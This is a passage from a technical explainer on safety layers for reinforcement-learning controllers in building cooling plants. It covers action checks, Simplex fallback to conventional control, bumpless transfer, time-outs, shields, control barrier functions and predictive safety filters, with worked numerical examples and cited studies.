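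Another reason is that a check can be much simpler than the program it checks. BCOOLER has to compare thousands of candidates, while the local check evaluates a single action, mostly by comparing numbers, so an engineer can read all of its rules. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a simple one checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the system always gives a correct answer, whatever errors the fast program contains.

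Sha points out that control is harder than sorting because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. A check can only establish whether a trusted controller could still recover the plant after the command is carried out.

The site's operators own the local rules, so they can tighten a limit before maintenance without waiting for the developers to release new software. They should avoid just installing a copy of the cloud's checking program. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains that copies of a program give no protection against design errors, because every copy contains the same ones.

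### What a typical check contains

Luo and colleagues do not list the checks that their building management system applied. A typical sequence would be:

1. **Sender and time stamp.** The system confirms that the message comes from the authorised controller and rests on recent sensor readings. The time stamp should belong to the readings and not just to the message. BCOOLER's software filled short gaps in the data with earlier measurements, so a message sent at 2:05 could depend partly on a reading from 1:50.
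2. **Operating mode.** The system confirms that an operator has enabled the learned controller and that the action suits the plant's current mode. Some chiller plants can cool water in cold weather without running the compressors, which requires different setpoints. BCOOLER always sent values for both modes, and the plant ignored those that did not apply.
3. **Range.** Each value has to lie between fixed limits. In one plant, the condenser water flow had to be between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute.
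4. **Rate of change.** The system compares each value with the current one and looks for steps that are too large.
5. **Equipment availability.** A request for three pumps fails if one of them is under repair.
6. **Interlocks.** An interlock is a rule that blocks a command until some condition holds. For example, a chiller cannot start until a sensor confirms that water is flowing through it. Interlocks apply to commands from people as well as from programs.

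An action has to pass every test. If the system checks the sender first, it does not have to examine the flow rate in a message that it should not have received.

Ordinary control equipment already includes several of these tests, though they may not apply to a remote program. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* documents the settings of a common type of networked industrial controller. The controller's upper and lower setpoint limits apply to values that an operator enters, but they apply to values from a remote program only if an engineer turns on a separate option. NI describes limits on how fast the setpoint may change only for a mode that uses a local setpoint. In another mode, a remote program sets the output directly, which can bypass both kinds of limit. A team connecting a learned controller to existing equipment could easily assume, wrongly, that these limits still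 protect it.

### Refusing, clipping or replacing an action

When an action fails the check, the local control system can reject it, clip the offending value to the nearest permitted one, or replace the whole action. Clipping can turn a safe combination of values into an unsafe one, even though it looks like the mildest response.

Suppose a chiller runs reliably only when its condenser water is at least 20°F warmer than its chilled water. The chilled water is now at 46°F and the condenser water at 67°F. The learned controller proposes lowering them to 42°F and 62°F, which keeps the required difference but puts the chilled water below the site's 44°F minimum.

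| Response | Chilled water (°F) | Condenser water (°F) | Difference (°F) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the chilled-water value | 44 | 62 | 18 | Unsafe |
| Refuse only the chilled-water value | 46 | 62 | 16 | Unsafe |
| Refuse the whole action | 46 | 67 | 21 | Safe |
| Replace it with the nearest safe pair | 44 | 64 | 20 | Safe |

The clipped value of 44°F is acceptable by itself, but the learned controller chose 62°F to go with 42°F, not 44°F. A simple precaution is to test the combination again after clipping and reject it if it fails.

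Rate limits can cause the same problem while the plant is moving to a safe pair of settings. If the chilled water setting moves from 50 to 44°F and the condenser water setting from 72 to 64°F, both the starting and final pairs satisfy the rule. But if the chilled water setting may fall by 1°F per step and the condenser water setting by 2°F, the settings after three steps are 47 and 66°F, only 19°F apart.

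Refusing the whole action is the easiest response to understand and audit, but the plant then keeps its old settings. These become less suitable as the weather and load change, so several refusals in a row should probably trigger the fallback. Replacing an action can preserve more of the learned controller's savings, but the program then has to calculate how the values interact. The more it calculates, the harder it is to review, especially if it also predicts the plant's future behaviour, as the filters in the next section do.

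The learned controller also needs a record of the change. If the plant ran at 44°F but the training data say 42°F, the networks will attribute the effect of 44°F to 42°F. Recording only the corrected action creates a different problem. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated it on a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. In one version of the training, a trusted controller replaced each unsafe action and the learned controller was trained on the replacement. In the other, the learned controller received a large penalty for the unsafe action, and the trusted controller then ended the run safely.

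Phan and colleagues tested the trained controllers from 1,000 starting positions. Those trained on replacements produced an unsafe action in every run, and those trained with penalties produced none. This held for two RL algorithms. A pendulum is much simpler than a chiller plant, but the experiment suggests that a learned controller can come to depend on the check that corrects it. A plant should therefore log the proposed action, the action it carried out and the reason for any difference.

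### What a check of single actions misses

A static check evaluates each action separately, so it can pass a series of actions that together have a bad result. For example, a plant may have a tank that stores 4,000 ton-hours of cooling and can release at most 800 tons at a time. A controller that releases 800 tons from 9 a.m. stays within the limit, but the tank is empty by 2 p.m. If the load at 3 p.m. exceeds the chillers' capacity by 500 tons, the building gets too warm.

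Wear can build up in a similar way. A setpoint that alternates between 44 and 46°F every five minutes stays within its range and changes by only 2°F at a time, but the equipment has to respond 288 times a day.

Engineers can give the check some memory. The two-hour rule for switching chillers is an example, and a minimum tank level for each hour of the day would solve the storage problem. Each such rule covers one pattern that someone anticipated. Catching other patterns requires predicting what the actions will lead to.

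### What triggered the fallback in the cooling trials

In the trials that Luo and colleagues describe, the conventional controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building management system ignored them until its operator flipped a switch. After that, control could return to the conventional controller in any of these ways:

- BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.
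- BCOOLER produced no action, because of a software bug or a conflict between limits.
- The developers or Trane disabled BCOOLER because they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

Either party could stop BCOOLER, but after a manual withdrawal it could resume only once Trane had flipped the switch again. It is unclear from the published account whether this was also required after an automatic fallback. The arrangement was sensible because neither party needed the other's agreement to return the plant to its usual rules.

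CISA warns that problems with an AI system in direct control can escalate before operators notice them, which is why automatic triggers matter. It advises owners to set thresholds for poor performance as well as for safety. In a cooling plant, a performance threshold could end a trial if energy use stayed above the conventional controller's for a week.

The triggers also exposed faulty data. Luo and colleagues discovered some bad sensor readings only after the plant had "kicked out" BCOOLER. These readings had passed the automatic data checks, so BCOOLER must have been using them to choose actions for a while.

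BCOOLER's constraint trigger acts after the plant has crossed a limit. That was tolerable for these buildings, but if the plant must never cross a limit, the conventional controller has to take over before the plant reaches it.

### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for making that switch in time. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that factories could change control software without stopping production. They describe a plant whose line manager refused a proven improvement because the last attempt to modify the code had shut the process down. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", Sha's 2001 paper, presented the general idea, which researchers now apply to learned controllers.

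*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the plant. The simple controller only has to keep the plant safe and can perform worse than the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design.

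The monitor relies on a recoverable region $\mathcal{R}$, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe. Phan and colleagues define it with two conditions. No state in $\mathcal{R}$ is unsafe, and if the simple controller is in charge, the plant never leaves $\mathcal{R}$:

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the simple controller's action in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when action $a$ is taken in state $s$. The monitor lets the learned controller take action $a$ only if $f(s,a)$ is also in $\mathcal{R}$.

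In a chiller plant, suppose that the supply water is warming by 0.5°F per step and the limit is 45°F. The conventional controller needs three steps to stop the rise, perhaps because it has to start a pump, open a valve and start another chiller. The water warms by a further 1.5°F during that time, so the switch must come by

$$45 - 3 \times 0.5 = 43.5\ ^\circ\text{F}$$

A monitor that waits for a reading above 43.5°F will switch slightly too late. If the reading is 43.4°F, the learned controller stays in charge, the next reading is 43.9°F, and the water peaks at 45.4°F. The monitor has to switch at any reading above 43.0°F, because the next one could exceed 43.5°F. Phan and colleagues list this correction, which shrinks the region by the furthest the plant can move in one step, among the ways to build a monitor. If the sensor may read 0.5°F too low, the threshold drops to 42.5°F.

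Each of these margins uses more energy because it keeps the water colder. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots by recalculating the safe region for the current situation and choosing among several trusted controllers. A cooling plant could do something similar. If a spare chiller were already running, the conventional controller might need one step instead of three, which would raise the threshold from 43.0 to 44.0°F.

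### How far to trust the conventional controller

Simplex guarantees safety only if the simple controller is reliable. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft was supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the older rules could handle.

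Conventional chiller rules have also been used for a long time, but that is weaker assurance than a proof. In one of the cooling trials, the conventional rules sometimes broke the observation constraints, and Luo and colleagues do not report a recoverable region for those rules. Returning to them usefully gives the operators behaviour they know, but it does not ensure that the water will stay below 45°F.

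Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it still works under the faults the designers assumed. Running the conventional controller on separate hardware at the site helps meet the first two requirements. The third is harder to meet because both controllers may depend on the same sensors and machines. If a temperature sensor sticks at 42°F, the monitor may never switch to the conventional controller. A threshold calculated for three working chillers may also be too high when one has broken down.

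### Smooth transfer

A sudden change of controller can disturb the plant even when both controllers work well. Consider a PI loop, which is a PID loop without the part that responds to the speed of change. Its output is

$$u = Ke + I$$

where $e$ is the current error, $K$ is the gain and $I$ is the integral term, which builds up from past errors. Suppose that the learned controller has been setting a cooling valve directly and has left it 40% open. The gain is 2 and the water is 0.5°F too warm. For the loop to start at the same valve position, the software sets

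$$I = 40 - 2 \times 0.5 = 39$$

The valve stays at 40% at the moment of transfer and then moves gradually as the loop corrects the error. If the software had kept an integral term of 25 from the last time the loop ran, the valve would have jumped to 26% and the water would have become warmer still. The controllers described in NI's documentation have a standard mechanism to prevent such a jump, in which the lower-level block reports its current value to the block about to take over.

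In most of the plants described so far, the learned controller sends setpoints and the loops below it keep running, so any jump at the switch to conventional control is in the setpoint. If the learned controller was using 50°F and under the conventional rules it should be 44°F, lowering the setpoint by 0.5°F every five minutes takes an hour. The Simplex calculation has to include this hour in the conventional controller's response time. A slow ramp suits a routine switch, but a plant close to a limit may need a faster and rougher change.

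The conventional rules also depend on recent history, such as when each chiller last started, so the conventional controller needs a record of what the learned controller did. Sha and colleagues address this by replacing control software in stages. The new software first receives the current data and any stored information, and calculates outputs that the system monitors but does not use. Once those outputs have settled, the system switches to the new software. A conventional controller could run in the background this way continuously, ready to take over.

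### When commands stop arriving

The local control system also needs a timer, because the check cannot detect a command that never arrives. In NI's description, if a remote program fails to update a setpoint within a chosen time, the controller "sheds" to another mode. This can be automatic mode, where the feedback loop continues with a local setpoint, or manual mode, where a person sets the output.

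The length of the time-out is a compromise between frequent fallbacks and running on old instructions. Suppose a learned controller sends a command every five minutes, or 288 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random. A plant that falls back after one missed command will do so about three times a day. If it waits for two misses in a row, it will fall back about once every 35 days, but it may run for ten minutes or more on old instructions. Real losses tend to come in clusters, for instance when a router fails, so waiting would prevent fewer fallbacks than in this example.

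### Why stopping or holding is not always safe

Stopping is a safe response for some machines. Sha and colleagues call a system fail-safe if it causes no damage when it fails, and recommend a separate safety controller for systems that are not fail-safe. A data centre's cooling plant is not fail-safe, because the servers keep producing heat after the chillers stop.

Holding the last settings is often better for a few minutes, but the result depends on which setting the plant holds. If it holds a chilled-water setpoint of 50°F, the feedback loop still responds to changes in load, although 50°F may be too warm by the afternoon. If it holds a valve at 40%, the water warms as the load grows, and no controller corrects it.

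The learned controller can also lose control halfway through a procedure. If this happens during the chiller start-up sequence described at the beginning, when the new chiller's valve is half open, the plant has to either finish the sequence or reverse it in an orderly way. Freezing every setting would leave the running chillers at reduced load without the new one in service.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, discusses the same problem in industrial robots and recommends approving in advance how each action can be exited. To test these exits, engineers withdraw authorisation at random moments and compare the machine's behaviour with the plan. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes a withdrawal from a fault, since an action can still be safe after its authorisation is withdrawn. For example, a manager who switches off the learned controller for an audit has no reason to want an emergency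 stop.

### Switching back

With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth between the two controllers. For example, if the conventional controller takes over above 43.0°F and gives control back below it, the learned controller may let the water warm to 43.1°F, the conventional controller then cools it to 42.9°F, and the cycle starts again. Each round may move valves and start pumps. Safety filters, which correct individual actions, can have a similar problem, and Jäger and colleagues list this rapid switching, known as chattering, among the filters' disadvantages.

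The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it, such as water below 42°F for 30 minutes. Phan and colleagues propose two general versions. The monitor can wait until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary, or it can simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control only if the simulation triggers no new fallback. In their experiments, which included a simulated rover and an artificial pancreas, the exact distance or number of steps made little difference.

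In Phan and colleagues' model, the choice of return condition does not affect safety, because the monitor can always switch again. In a chiller plant, however, if the learned controller turns off a chiller soon after regaining control, the two-hour rule may prevent the conventional controller from restarting it. The recoverable region therefore has to account for how long each machine must stay off, as well as the temperatures.

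A learned controller that regains control unchanged is also likely to repeat its mistake when the same conditions recur. According to Phan and colleagues, the simple controller in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it has taken over. In their version, the learned controller keeps proposing actions in the background, and the software retrains it with penalties for the unsafe ones. A real plant that did this would return control to a version that nobody has tested in the ways described in the previous section.

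Requiring a person to switch the learned controller back on gives staff a chance to find the cause of the fallback first. It also reduces savings, because after a fallback at 6 on a Friday evening, the plant might run on its old rules for 62 hours until staff return on Monday at 8. The equipment described in NI's documentation allows either automatic or manual return, since every shedding option has a version that prevents automatic return. A reasonable policy would be to let the learned controller resume by itself after a short loss of communication, but to require a person's approval after it breaks a limit.

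### How often fallbacks happen

Very little field data exists on fallbacks to conventional control, and neither Google nor Luo and colleagues report how many occurred. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling in buildings and still describe field demonstrations as rare. They recommend that future trials focus more on costs, labour and other practical difficulties.

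Mulayim and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from operational problems, such as communication errors between programs, rather than from the control algorithms. If that is typical, time-outs and data checks may prevent more failures than a better learning algorithm would.

The trials have also been short. Before their own month-long test, Mulayim and colleagues could find only 43 days of published field tests of RL in homes, from four studies. Even if none of those tests had needed a fallback, 43 days would be too short to rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a rate of about one fallback every two weeks.

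A useful log would give the time, cause and length of each fallback, the plant's condition at transfer, and who approved the return. It would also make the savings figures easier to interpret. A controller that saves 13% while running, but runs only 80% of the time, saves about 10% overall.

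## Safety filters that look ahead

A static check compares a proposed action with fixed limits, so it can pass an action that makes the plant unsafe several steps later. A safety filter predicts the action's later effects. It passes the action if the plant could still be kept safe afterwards, and otherwise changes or replaces it. Researchers have proved strong guarantees for such filters, but most tests have used simulations or robots.

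### Safe sets

A plant can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. This can happen when the water is just below its 45°F limit and still warming, and extra cooling takes several steps to arrive.

A safe set excludes such states. Every state in the set respects the limits, and from every state at least one available action leads to another state in the set. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

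$$\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{C} \text{ there is an available } a \text{ with } f(s,a) \in \mathcal{C}$$

The condition holds at every later state too, so the plant can stay in the set indefinitely. The recoverable region in the Simplex design is similar, but it depends on what one particular fallback controller would do. A safe set allows for any action the equipment can carry out, so the largest safe set is at least as big as any recoverable region for the same plant.

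### A linear safety layer

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a filter that looks one step ahead and needs only a few lines of code. Data centre cooling was one of its intended uses, and one co-author, Cosmin Paduraru, later worked on the trials in commercial buildings.

Their filter predicts each limited reading $c$, such as a temperature, with a formula that is linear in the action:

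$$c_{\text{next}} \approx c + g^{\top} a$$

The vector $g$ states how strongly each part of the action affects the reading. A small neural network calculates it from the current state. If the proposed action $\hat{a}$ would take the reading above its limit $C$, the filter finds the closest action that would not:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c + g^{\top}\hat{a} - C}{g^{\top}g}\right), \qquad a = \hat{a} - \lambda g$$

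In one example, the water is at 44.6°F, the limit is 45°F, and two adjustments raise the temperature by 0.3 and 0.4°F per unit. The controller proposes one unit of each, which gives a prediction of 45.3°F. The excess is 0.3°F and $g^{\top}g$ is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so $\lambda$ is 1.2. The filter reduces the adjustments to 0.64 and 0.52 units, with the larger cut to the one that has the stronger effect, and the prediction falls to 45°F.

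The formula is correct only if at most one limit needs a correction at a time. This assumption suits a robot near a single wall better than a chiller plant with 24 observation constraints. If the plant also has a cap on electrical power, the extra cooling needed to lower the temperature can push the power above the cap. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking combinations of limits when there are few, or learning one joint model for several limits. They tried the joint model only briefly.

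They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the edges. In ten training runs of each task, the learned controller with the layer never broke a limit. When the team instead added penalties to the reward, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, whichever penalty zone they tried. The layer's result depended partly on a safety margin. For the ball, it began correcting actions a tenth of the field's width before the real edge.

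The team trained the prediction model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. When they held one random action fixed through each episode, the model predicted more accurately but the layer gave less protection. Luo and colleagues ran into the same problem in their building data. An operator would not allow random actions on that scale in a working plant.

### Shields built from a finite model

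Looking one step ahead is not enough if an action commits the plant for longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

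The valve can safely open only at 93 litres or below. If it opens at 94 litres, it must stay open for three seconds, and the level could reach 100 if nobody draws any water. Looking only one second ahead would miss this danger, because the tank will hold at most 96 litres by then.

The team's software finds this threshold automatically. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "if the valve closes, it stays closed for the next two steps". They also supply a simplified model of the tank with a finite number of states. The software combines the rules and the model into a game with 602 states, in which an imaginary opponent chooses the worst flows that the model permits. It finds every state from which the valve can be operated safely whatever the opponent does. The resulting filter, called a shield, blocks any action that could lead out of those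 states.

A shield can give the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from, much as BCOOLER removes candidates before comparing their energy use. It can also check the action the controller chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. In simulation, the software built the tank's shield in under a second, and controllers with a shield found the best policy significantly faster than those without one.

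Finite models grow quickly with the number of quantities they track. Twelve quantities with ten levels each have a trillion combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the model smaller by including only what matters for the safety rules. The tank's heater, for example, affects energy use but not the water level, so the shield can ignore it.

A replacement action can also be safe but unhelpful. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a shield which steps in only at the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their method simulates several steps with the shield active and uses the results to pick a better replacement. In the simple grid worlds where they tested it, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path.

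### A barrier on water temperature

Temperatures and flows vary continuously, so engineers often describe the safe set with a function instead of a list of states. A control barrier function $h$ is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem from the 1940s that a system stays in a set if $h$ never decreases at the set's edge. The modern version also limits how fast $h$ may fall elsewhere, so the filter starts to slow the system before it reaches the edge.

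For a controller that acts in steps, *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the rule as

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, each step may cover at most 30% of the remaining distance to the limit. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter more cautious.

Consider an invented plant in which the water warms by 0.5°F per step, and each unit of cooling $u$ lowers it by 0.2°F:

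$$T_{\text{next}} = T + 0.5 - 0.2u, \qquad h = 45 - T$$

The water is at 44°F and the learned controller proposes $u = 0.2$. The filter works as follows:

1. The value 0.2 is within the permitted range for $u$, so the range check passes.
2. The predicted temperature is 44 + 0.5 − 0.04 = 44.46°F, which is below the limit.
3. The current distance to the limit is $h = 1$, so the next one must be at least 0.7. The water may therefore reach at most 44.3°F.
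4. Solving 44.5 − 0.2u ≤ 44.3 gives $u \ge 1$. The filter picks the permitted value closest to the proposal, which is 1.

If the model may be wrong by 0.2°F in either direction, the filter has to plan for the worst case. The condition becomes 44.7 − 0.2u ≤ 44.3, so $u$ must be at least 2. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines the general robust condition, which requires a single available action to work for every disturbance in a stated set. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) points out that planning for the worst case requires more conservative actions.

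### When the equipment cannot deliver enough cooling

The required cooling rises as the water approaches the limit. The version of the rule without model error requires $u \ge 2.5 - 1.5h$, or at least 1 at 44°F and 2.5 at 45°F. The table shows the plant over seven steps, assuming the controller keeps proposing 0.2.

| Step | No filter (°F) | Filter, enough cooling (°F) | Filter, $u$ at most 2 (°F) |
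|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.00 | 44.00 | 44.00 |
| 1 | 44.46 | 44.30 | 44.30 |
| 2 | 44.92 | 44.51 | 44.51 |
| 3 | 45.38 | 44.66 | 44.66 |
| 4 | 45.84 | 44.76 | 44.76 |
| 5 | 46.30 | 44.83 | 44.86 |
| 6 | 46.76 | 44.88 | 44.96 |
| 7 | 47.22 | 44.92 | 45.06 |

With enough cooling, the water keeps getting closer to 45°F without crossing it. If cooling is limited to 2, the filter cannot provide the 2.14 needed after step 4. Even at full cooling, the water then warms by 0.1°F per step and crosses the limit at step 7. If each step takes five minutes, the filter delays the violation from 15 minutes to 35.

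When no permitted action exists, the software can only set cooling to maximum, raise an alarm or start the fallback. The conventional controller will do no better unless it can use extra equipment, such as a spare chiller.

Engineers could have predicted this failure at the design stage. The function $45 - T$ is a valid barrier function for this plant only if the equipment can always deliver at least 2.5 units, or 3.5 with the allowance for model error. If it can deliver only less than that, no temperature is safe indefinitely. The plant can still get through a hot spell of known length if the water starts colder. For example, two hours at 0.1°F per step adds 2.4°F, so water that starts at 42.6°F would just reach 45°F at the end.

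Real plants are harder to describe this way. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) identifies the difficulty of finding a suitable $h$ as the method's main drawback. If extra cooling takes several steps to arrive, $h$ must depend on more than the temperature.

### Predictive filters and backup plans

A predictive filter calculates a route to safety for each proposed action, so it doesn't need a formula. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version. The software simulates the proposed action, followed by a fixed number of actions from a backup controller. If the simulated plant reaches a known safe state without breaking a limit, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

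After the filter accepts an action, the rest of the simulated plan is still available at the next step. If the filter finds no safe way to carry out the controller's next proposal, it can always continue with the old plan, provided the simulation was accurate.

Suppose the backup plan for a chiller plant is to start another pump, which takes two steps, and the water warms by 0.5°F in each step. The water is at 43.9°F, and the proposed action would take it to 44.2°F. The barrier rule above would allow this because it permits anything up to 44.23°F. The predictive filter adds the 1°F of warming while the pump starts, predicts a peak of 45.2°F and rejects the action. It would accept any action that keeps the next temperature at or below 44.0°F.

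Cooling plants often have an obvious backup plan. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) notes that a data centre can generally keep its air cold enough by setting the fans and water flow very high. This is expensive, but the filter only has to check that these settings would work, and the plant rarely has to use them.

More advanced filters search for the smallest change to the proposed action that still leaves a safe plan available, which requires solving a model-predictive control problem at every step. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a filter that learns its corrections instead and compares it with the standard kind on simulated systems, including four connected water tanks.

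In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a filter to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall within a set number of time steps. Looking further ahead helped the filter catch more of the falls that develop slowly, but the longer predictions were harder to learn and could make the filter too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

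### Whether filtering costs performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a filter can make a controller safer without making it less efficient, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Their theorem applies to a perfect filter, which always produces a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. An action is safe here if the next state is certain to lie in the largest safe set.

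Let $V^*$ be the best expected total reward of any policy that never breaks a limit. If training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result with the filter in place, then that policy, run through the same filter, satisfies

$$V \ge V^* - \varepsilon$$

A perfect filter does not change the best safe policy, so that policy is still available to the learning program. Every action that reaches the plant is safe, so no policy can gain by breaking a limit. The theorem also establishes that the plant stays in the safe set throughout training, and that a learning method that converges on ordinary problems of this type still converges with the filter.

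Apart from some technical requirements, the theorem has four conditions:

- Training always starts inside the safe set.
- The plant's behaviour and the reward formula do not change over time.
- The reward at each step is bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

Chiller plants meet the second condition only roughly, because heat exchangers get dirty and technicians replace parts. The fourth condition is even harder to meet. The barrier filter in the worked example is not perfect even if its model is exact, because it overrode a safe action. With 3 units of cooling available, the plant could have let the water reach 44.46°F and then held it there. The override does little harm in this case, since the controller can still approach 45°F, only more slowly.

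The allowance for model error reduces efficiency more. If the filter plans for an extra 0.2°F of warming that doesn't happen, it keeps the water no warmer than about 44.33°F in steady running. In the office plant that Zhao and colleagues simulated, a difference of that size changed the chiller's efficiency by roughly 1%.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive round a circle without hitting walls or pillars. The filter that simulated a backup plan allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. A faster filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. With either filter, the cars received at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and on the circle task the cars with the backup-plan filter received significantly more.

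Every backup plan for the car can end safely with the car stopped, but a data centre's cooling has to keep running, so its backup plan must end in a safe state that the plant can maintain.

### Training with the filter in place

The theorem assumes that the same filter operates in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tests how much this matters. Two four-legged robots compete on a small field to reach the opponent's line first, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force failures. They then trained the playing policy with the filter in place and kept the same filter for the matches.

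They compared this method with four others that trained without a filter, and then added the filter to those four for the matches only. The table gives simulation results for their method and two of the alternatives. Each row covers 31,200 games of each type, and the safe rate is the share of games without a violation.

| Training method | Filter during matches | Wins, equal roles | Safe, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe, attack and defence |
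|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Training game ends at a violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Training game ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian method | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian method | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

When both robots had equal roles, adding the filter after training made all four alternatives safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack-and-defence game, adding it late did harm. It lowered the win rate of the policy trained by ending games at a violation by 22 percentage points and made it no safer. The size of that drop is uncertain because the unfiltered version's win rate varied considerably between training runs. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the filter's constant corrections, which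 disrupted play because policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions.

The team also tested a real robot against a person, with ten trials in each role. Their method succeeded in seven of ten trials both as attacker and as defender, compared with five and six respectively for the best alternative. There were few trials, and the alternatives ran without the filter, so the results do not show how much training with the filter helped. The robot also broke a safety rule in three of its 20 trials, a rate that would make a learned filter useless on a reactor.

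*FAITH* (2026) similarly reports that the controller's reward fell and its safety got slightly worse when the researchers stopped training it through its filter.

A controller trained with a filter can come to depend on it, as happened in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a shield which replaces actions must stay on after training, even if the controller received a penalty for each correction.

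In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the robot's dependence on its filter. They trained a humanoid robot with a barrier filter and also rewarded it for choosing safer actions by itself. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world with no filter running. This is evidence that a controller can learn from its filter, but a plant gains little by removing the filter afterwards, because keeping it takes some computing time and protects against situations that were missing from the training.

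In a plant, the learned controller and its filter would therefore need to be approved together. If an engineer tightens a limit in the filter, the filter may keep correcting the actions the controller proposes, and the controller's savings could drop even though the plant is safer.

### Tests on real equipment

No published trial appears to have tested a learned controller behind a safe-set or backup-plan filter in a working heating, cooling or chemical plant. BCOOLER came closest. It filtered actions by their predicted effects but did not check whether a safe action would still be available afterwards.

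Simpler protection is more common. In the house where Mulayim and colleagues tested RL for a month, the safety layer blocked any thermostat setting below 17°C. This static check was probably enough, because a house cools slowly and the thermostat still controlled the heating.

Filters have run on other kinds of machine. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes a predictive filter on a real loader in construction-site conditions. A controller trained by RL in simulation regulates the loader's speed, and the filter predicts how the loader and controller will behave together, with a margin for prediction errors. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a barrier filter on an electric motor drive that needed at most 28 of the 150 microseconds available for each decision. For a filter this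 simple on a chiller plant that acts every five minutes, computing time would hardly matter, and it would be harder to get an accurate model.

Most work on energy systems has stayed in simulation:

- Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, added a safety layer to a controller for a network that cools several buildings. The layer protected limits on electrical power, which matter to the grid, while the reward covered the temperatures in the buildings.
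- *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) presents a filter for a simulated building that needs no model. It adjusts each action according to the current room temperature and electricity price.
- *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tests barrier filters on a standard model of a power grid. Without them, the frequency at several devices fell more than 0.07 Hz below its normal value; with them, it stayed inside that band.
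- *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes a scheme for data centres that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest allowed one and tests candidate policies in a digital twin first.

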